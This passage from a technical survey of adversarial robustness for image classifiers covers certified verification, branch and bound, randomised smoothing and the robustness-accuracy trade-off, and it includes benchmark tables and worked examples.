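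In a deeper network, an overestimate in one layer widens the ranges in the next. Wider ranges make the triangles larger and leave the sign of more units uncertain, so the errors build up. Larger changes to the input have the same effect. On random networks, Wong and Kolter found the bound extremely accurate for small ε and much weaker for large ε.

A better solver would not help in the example, because 1 is already the exact solution of the relaxed problem. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested whether the same is true of real networks. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve relaxed problems exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR. The exact solutions did not significantly narrow the gap between the PGD attack and the faster verifiers already in use, which suggests that most of the gap came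 from the relaxation or from weaknesses in PGD.

This barrier applies to methods that relax one ReLU at a time with the triangle relaxation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduces a tighter relaxation for single units and reports a fast algorithm that beat the best bound the triangle can give. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) uses cone constraints, the same type that result from ellipsoids in linear classification.

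### Branch and bound

A verifier can close the gap by dividing the problem into cases. In the four-unit example, the first case is x between 0 and 1. The first unit then outputs x, and the second and fourth output 0. Only relu(2x - 1) still needs a triangle, and the relaxed maximum falls from 1 to 0.5. By symmetry it is also 0.5 for x between -1 and 0, which proves that the output never exceeds 0.5.

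Branch and bound repeats this step. It computes a bound, discards the case if the bound proves it safe, and otherwise splits the case, usually by fixing whether one uncertain unit's input is positive or negative. Given enough time, it ends with either a proof or a harmful input, which makes it a complete method. But 30 uncertain units can produce 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. Exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in general.

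In practice, researchers set a time limit for each proof. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, allowed at most 600 seconds per image. An image not proved safe by then does not count towards certified accuracy, even if no harmful change exists. An annual competition compares verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The teams had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers released the final test sets.

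### Training on the bound

Verification works much better if the designer trains the network for it. Wong and Kolter minimise the loss at the worst scores that their dual bound permits. Every step of the bound's calculation is differentiable, so the usual training algorithms apply. The table compares their method with ordinary training, using images of digits, pictures of clothing, and sensor readings of people's activities.

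| Data set and ε | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Proved limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | On the bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | On the bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity, 0.05 | Ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| Human activity, 0.05 | On the bound | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |

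For the second MNIST network, the true worst-case error over all attacks within the limit is between 4.11% and 5.82% on the test images.

A new image has no known label, so the designer can only check whether the predicted class stays the same throughout the box. If it does, an alteration within the limit cannot have turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, though the prediction may still be wrong for other reasons. If the check fails, the image may still be harmless, because the bound may be too loose.

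Training with a tighter bound often doesn't produce a better network. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with several bounds at ε = 0.3. Interval bounds, the loosest, gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%. A relaxation equivalent to Wong and Kolter's gave 69.8%, and CROWN, the tightest of those compared, gave 70.2%.

Part of the explanation is that training changes the network as well as the loss. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) that interval bounds can be very weak for networks in general but become tight for a network trained on them. This training penalises arrangements such as relu(x) + relu(-x), for which the bounds are loose.

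That explains why interval bounds succeed, but not why tighter ones fail. Jovanović and colleagues proved that if training always found the best weights, a strictly tighter relaxation could never give lower certified accuracy. The difficulty must therefore be in finding good weights, and Jovanović and colleagues identify two causes.

One cause is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. CROWN uses the top edge of the triangle but only one of the two lower edges, v ≥ 0 if -l is at least u and v ≥ t otherwise. For a unit with u = 1, moving l from -1.01 to -0.99 switches the edge, and the lowest permitted output drops from 0 to -0.99. The gradient does not reflect this jump. The other cause is that some bounds depend on the weights in a highly non-linear way, which also makes gradient steps unreliable. Interval bounds have neither problem. When Jovanović and colleagues modified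 the other relaxations to remove one fault, they often made another worse.

Recent methods combine interval bounds with adversarial training. One common loss is

(1 - α) × loss at the change found by PGD + α × loss from the interval bounds.

The first part underestimates the worst-case loss and the second overestimates it. Their mixture may be above or below the true value, so a low mixture does not prove that the worst-case loss is low. Branch and bound provides the proof after training.

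### Certified and robust accuracy compared

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained pairs of networks, a teacher and a student, with the same seven-layer design. The teacher received adversarial training. The student learned to give the same answers on attacked images as the teacher gave on the originals, while a second term in its loss kept the interval bounds tight.

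| Data set and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | About 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
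| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | About 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

A certified accuracy of zero means that the verifier proved no image robust, not that an attack exists for every image. For the CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255, the true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 42%. There is also little evidence behind the zeros, since Melis and colleagues tried only the first ten test images of each set, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. De Palma tested similar teachers on 500 images and certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and none at 8/255, but 17.4% on TinyImageNet. At a rate of 17.4%, a sample of ten images would include no certified images about 15% of the time.

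For the students, the gap between robust and certified accuracy is at most about three percentage points, so verification now leaves little doubt about the robustness of networks trained for it. But the students are much less accurate than the best adversarially trained networks, which exceed 73% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Those networks are also far larger and were trained on millions of generated images, so the need for a proof explains only part of the difference.

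Progress on CIFAR-10 has been greater at a perturbation size of 2/255 than at 8/255. At 2/255, training on interval bounds alone gives 55.99% certified accuracy, about nine points below the student's 65.08%. At 8/255 it gives 35.28%, almost the same as the student's 35.84%. De Palma's own teacher-based method also made no clear difference to certified accuracy at 8/255, where its confidence interval overlapped with that of the method without a teacher.

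The highest certified accuracy Melis and colleagues list at 8/255 is 40.39%, for SortNet, which doesn't use ReLUs. Its design ensures that no output changes by more than the largest change in any input. If the correct class leads every other by more than 2ε, no change in the box can alter the prediction, and a single ordinary pass is enough to prove this. SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 is higher than the student's accuracy under attack, but at 2/255 SortNet certifies only 56.94%.

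### The cost of larger networks

Training Wong and Kolter's MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics processor, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. They considered their method completely infeasible for ImageNet because it needs a pass for every number in the image.

Interval bounds avoid most of that computation during training, but complete verification is still slow. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* tests networks with about 0.17 to 1.05 million weights, while Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained networks with more than 300 million. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used a cluster with four H100 processors per node for complete verification on every dataset except MNIST. De Palma's largest test used ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Even at ε = 1/255, his network's certified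 accuracy was 14.12% and its clean accuracy was 28.62%.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, treat the network as a black box and build a new classifier from it. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. This works only if the network can recognise noisy images, so they train it on noisy images.

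If the most common class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, the smoothed classifier's answer is the same for every image within Euclidean distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) - Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With two classes, p_B = 1 - p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof is another minimax argument. For two classes, the designer knows only p_A, so the adversary may choose any network with that probability as well as any change δ. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst network is a linear classifier with its boundary perpendicular to δ, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the image. Moving the image by δ towards that boundary lowers the probability of the first class to

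Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) - ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). No larger radius is possible without knowing more about the network. If the network really is a linear classifier, R equals the exact distance to its boundary.

No one can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It uses a first batch of 100 noisy copies to pick the likely class and a second batch of 100,000 to measure how often that class occurs. Suppose σ = 0.5 and 95,000 of the second batch receive this class. Then, with 99.9% confidence, p_A is at least about 94.8%. Bounding p_B by 1 - p_A gives R = 0.5 × 1.62, or about 0.81.

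The 99.9% refers only to the random noise. For any one image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large, so on average up to ten of every 10,000 certified images could have invalid certificates. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it, and doesn't guarantee the answer is correct.

The sample size also limits the radius. Even if every copy receives the same class, the largest radius that can be certified is 2.46σ with 1,000 copies and 3.81σ with 100,000. In use, the classifier also predicts from a sample of copies, and it abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change the true majority, but can bring it close enough to a tie that the classifier often abstains. On ordinary ImageNet images, the classifier abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

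Smoothing's great advantage is that it works with a network of any size or design. On full-size ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At radius 3, certified accuracy was 12% and clean accuracy was 44%. They tested 500 images, so the 49% has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. Certifying took 110 seconds per image, while a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

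A Euclidean radius of 0.5 allows one of an image's numbers to change by half its range, or a thousand of them to change by about 4/255 each. It does not cover the usual box for ImageNet, in which all 150,528 numbers may change by 4/255. The corners of that box are about 6.1 from the original image, twice the largest radius at which Cohen and colleagues report a certified accuracy for ImageNet.

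## Must protection cost accuracy on ordinary inputs?

In the spam test, FDROP was more accurate than the SVM even though nobody had deleted any words. Adversarially trained neural networks, however, are usually less accurate on unchanged inputs than ordinarily trained ones. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unchanged images correctly, about eight percentage points less than an ordinarily trained network.

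Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs is inherent to the task or comes from too little data and imperfect training. Both sides have proofs, but most concern simple invented distributions, and it is hard to tell which of those distributions real images resemble.

### A model in which the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution for which no classifier has both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. The label y is +1 or -1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and -y otherwise. Each of d weak features is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1.

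With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all d weak features, multiplied by the label, has mean η and standard deviation 1/√d, so the average has the right sign with probability Φ(η√d) = Φ(3), or 99.9%.

An adversary who can move every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the mean from η to -η. The average then has the right sign with probability Φ(-3), or 0.1%. The strong feature is always 1 or -1, so a move of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. It is the better choice in the worst case, but its clean accuracy is 4.9 percentage points lower than that of the average.

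A classifier cannot avoid the conflict by combining the features. Consider inputs with a strong feature of -1 and weak features typical of class +1. Without an attack, they come from the 5% of class +1 whose strong feature is wrong. The adversary can produce the same inputs from the 95% of class -1 whose strong feature is right. Any answer that is correct for the first group is wrong for the second, which is 19 times as large. Each percentage point of clean error therefore allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

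More data does not help, because the limit applies even to a designer who knows the distribution exactly. It does rest on three assumptions.

- **The strong feature is sometimes wrong.** If it always equalled the label, it would give 100% accuracy on both measures.
- **The adversary can move each weak feature by at least 2η.** If the limit were η/2, the average would still be right 93% of the time.
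- **A changed example keeps its original label.** After the attack, the weak features of a typical example favour the wrong class by about 66 million to 1, while the strong feature favours the right one by only 19 to 1. Someone who knew the distribution but not about the attack would therefore choose the wrong class at odds of over three million to one.

The third assumption makes sense if someone outside the model, such as a person looking at a picture, decides the label and ignores the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may get part of their accuracy from such features. They found some support for this in linear classifiers for MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to weakly predictive pixels, while robust training gave them none. As they trained ordinary classifiers on more of these pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

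### Choosing the exchange with TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give an even simpler example. A single feature lies between 0 and 1, and the two classes occupy alternating strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on unchanged inputs, but the adversary can move every input into a strip of the other class, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts +1 is wrong half the time with or without the adversary, so it is the minimax choice. Accuracy and robustness conflict here only because the allowed changes alter the true class.

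Zhang, El Ghaoui and colleagues also split the robust error into the ordinary error and the boundary error. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its boundary for an allowed change to move them across it. If a network misclassifies 10% of images and another 35% are correct but too close to the boundary, its robust error is 45%.

Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

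minimise the average of L(f(x), y) + β × (the maximum over allowed x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))).

The first term compares the network's output on the unchanged input with the label. The second compares its outputs on the unchanged and changed inputs, without using the label. The designer sets the trade-off between the two terms through β. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training, while a very large β favours a network that gives the same output for every input.

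The table shows accuracies for several values of β. The limit on changes was 0.1 for MNIST and 0.031, about 8/255, for CIFAR-10.

| β | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD attack | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41% | 91.09% | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 99.28% | 94.75% | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 99.24% | 95.57% | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 99.16% | 95.65% | 81.72% | 50.64% |

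On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2 points. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 2.1 points but raises accuracy under attack by only 1.0. On MNIST, protection reduces clean accuracy by almost nothing over the whole range of β.

These figures come from one network and one training method, and other choices can improve both accuracies. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) varies how often training uses unchanged CIFAR-10 images. Using them more often raised a smaller network's clean accuracy from 92.08% to 92.77% and its accuracy at 8/255 from 43.45% to 44.85%. It also raised a larger network's clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56%, but lowered its accuracy at 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%.

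### Robustness can require more data

A robust and accurate classifier may exist and still be hard to learn. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) examines two Gaussian classes in d dimensions with means θ and -θ, where θ has length √d and every feature has independent noise of standard deviation σ. If σ is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4), a single training example x with label y is enough for a linear classifier with weights w = yx to reach a clean error of 1%.

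If the adversary can move every feature by ε, a robust error of 1% takes on the order of ε²√d examples, for ε up to 1/4. This is nearly the best possible when σ is proportional to d^(1/4), because with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to 50%, whatever kind of classifier it produces.

The cause is the sum of absolute weights, which determines how much damage input errors within a box can do. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each entry of θ is 1 or -1, and σ = 5. If the weights are learned from one example, each weight has an error with standard deviation 5. These errors mostly cancel on new examples. The margin averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%.

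An adversary can exploit the errors in all the weights at once. The absolute weights add up to about 40,700, compared with 10,000 for the exact weights, so at ε = 0.25 the adversary lowers the margin by about 10,200. The classifier is then right only about half the time. Averaging five examples instead of using one raises its robust accuracy above 99.9%.

Five times the data is a modest requirement. The gap grows with the number of features, but the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so we can't use it to predict how many photographs a neural network needs. This model also has no trade-off between the two accuracies, since more examples improve both.

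The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the form of the data. Schmidt and colleagues also consider features that are always 1 or -1 and agree with the class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of 1 and -1 undoes every change smaller than 1, and it can learn from a single example. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and adding a rounding step greatly reduced the data needed for robustness. This may be one reason protection reduces accuracy so little on MNIST.

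### How a correct extra example can do harm

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) link the loss of clean accuracy to the shortage of data. They study linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. They assume that the true function is perfectly accurate and robust, and that no allowed change to an input alters the correct output.

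A small example similar to theirs has true weights (1, 0, 1) and one training input, (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Many weight vectors fit this input, and the standard method picks the shortest, (0, 0, 1). The designer then adds a changed copy of the input, (-0.1, 0.1, 1.1), whose true output is still 1. The shortest weight vector that fits both inputs is (0.5, -0.5, 1).

The new weights predict the changed copy correctly, and the first weight is closer to its true value. But the second weight, which was exactly right before, is now wrong. If the first two features are uncorrelated with mean 0 and have variances of 1 and 9, the average squared error on ordinary inputs rises from 1 to 2.5. The extra example was correct, but there were too few others to keep it from distorting the second weight. Enough examples to determine all three weights would eliminate this increase in error.

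On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed with more labelled images, as this explanation predicts. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, but lowered it with the full training sets. Both findings could be right if the gap first opens and later narrows as the training set grows, but neither experiment shows it closing completely.

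### Are real classes far enough apart?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. If any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the adversary can move an input by less than r, then the changed input is within r of its own class and more than r from every other class. A classifier that picks the nearest class is therefore always right.

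To see whether real images meet this condition, they measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value. The closest training images from different classes in CIFAR-10 are 0.212 apart, more than three times the 0.062 required when the adversary can change each value by 0.031. They also found enough separation in MNIST, and in two other image sets after removing a few faulty examples.

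They point out that the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues lacks this separation, because its classes overlap. But a sample would not reveal the overlap. In 50,000 examples from that distribution with 10,000 weak features, any two examples from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, while the adversary moves each feature by only 0.06. The sample would easily meet the separation condition, although no classifier is both accurate and robust on the distribution. With so many features, large distances between training examples are weak evidence that the classes don't overlap.

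Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only existing images, not the whole distribution. Their nearest-class rule also needs the distance to every possible member of each class, which a finite training set does not supply. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that learning can be hard even when the classes really are separated. For the separated distributions it considers, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows with the number of features, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy does not.

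Yang and colleagues' training experiments are better evidence that current methods cause part of the loss in clean accuracy. When they added dropout to TRADES with β = 3, clean accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, rose from 91.85% to 94.10%, and accuracy under PGD attack rose from 54.37% to 62.41%. The gap in clean accuracy between TRADES and ordinary training fell from 4.0 to 2.6 percentage points on SVHN, but only from 8.3 to 7.4 on CIFAR-10.

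### Using images without labels

The second term of TRADES needs no labels, so a designer can apply it to unlabeled images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) use this property in a method called robust self-training, described in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use its predictions as labels for the unlabelled images.
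3. Train a robust network on both sets together.

In the Gaussian model, this method provably achieves robustness with only as many labelled examples as ordinary accuracy requires, provided there are enough unlabelled examples. With 500,000 unlabelled images added to CIFAR-10, the method reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that adding unlabelled images gave over 95% of the robustness gain from adding the same number of labelled ones.

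But extra data also helps ordinary training. When Carmon and colleagues used the same unlabelled images without robust training, clean accuracy was 96.4% and robust accuracy was 0%. With equal data, robust training still lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TRADES without extra images lowered it by 10.4 points.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training removes the trade-off in their regression setting. Its ordinary error is no higher than that of standard training, and its robust error is as low as its ordinary error. The proof assumes noiseless outputs and full knowledge of the input distribution, which a sample of half a million images only approximates.

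### The cost measured on benchmarks

Studies of robust networks often report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel made this comparison in 2026 for the 186 robust networks in his survey. The third column of the table includes only networks for which he found the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same design. The last column compares the ten most robust networks with the best ordinary network of any design.

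| Data set and limit | Exact matches | Average loss, same design | Average loss, ten most robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points | 21.2 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 13.1 points |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs and only 500 training images per class, so the large loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs there fits the argument about scarce data. It would also fit the model of Tsipras and colleagues if finer distinctions between classes depend more on weak features.

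The same-design column is the fairer measure of the accuracy lost to protection, but it is still rough. The ordinary accuracies come from other publications, which used their own training recipes. About a quarter of the robust networks in each CIFAR set tested at 8/255 also used extra training data, which can make the drop in accuracy look smaller.

The loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs has shrunk over time. The robust CIFAR-10 networks published in 2020 averaged 84.6% clean accuracy, and those published in 2024 averaged 91.4%. On ImageNet the average rose from 60.3% to 77.4%, while the best ordinary network improved by less than one point. A loss fixed by the data would not shrink this way, so at least part of the earlier loss came from the methods. The remaining loss could come from either the data or the methods. *Robust Alignment* (2026) aims to raise clean and robust accuracy together,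 while *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

### Who bears the loss?

Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. Suppose that in the model of Tsipras and colleagues the strong feature is right for 99% of one class and 91% of the other. A classifier that relies on it still has an accuracy of 95%, but it loses less than one percentage point on the first class and almost nine on the second.

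Adversarial training also affects classes unevenly in real networks. According to *GF-Score* (2026), researchers first documented these differences around 2021, and later work found them to be systematic rather than random. *FERD* (2025) describes networks that become highly robust for some classes but stay vulnerable for others.

Designers can give the weaker classes more weight or wider margins, or train for the worst class, which is group DRO with classes as the groups. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several such methods, which try to even out robustness across classes without lowering it much overall. This can be difficult, and the survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) cites an experiment in which adjusting the class weights during training lowered overall performance.

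### Changes that alter the true class

Some of the loss in accuracy may come from teaching the network wrong labels. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that allowed changes never alter the correct label, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that, at 8/255, an attack can turn a CIFAR-10 image into a convincing picture of something else. If adversarial training produces such images, it penalises the network for correctly identifying what they now show.

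Ambiguous labels could have a similar effect, because a network cannot classify two identical pictures correctly if their labels differ. Yang and colleagues found one such conflict among the 73,257 training images of SVHN and three pairs of duplicates in a subset of ImageNet. These are too few to explain a loss of several percentage points, but they don't include pictures that appear only once and whose labels people would disagree about.

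Neither finding measures the effect on clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues removed the altered images only from the test, which left the network and its clean accuracy unchanged. Measuring the effect directly would require training the same network twice, once with the usual changes and once without the changes that alter what an image shows.
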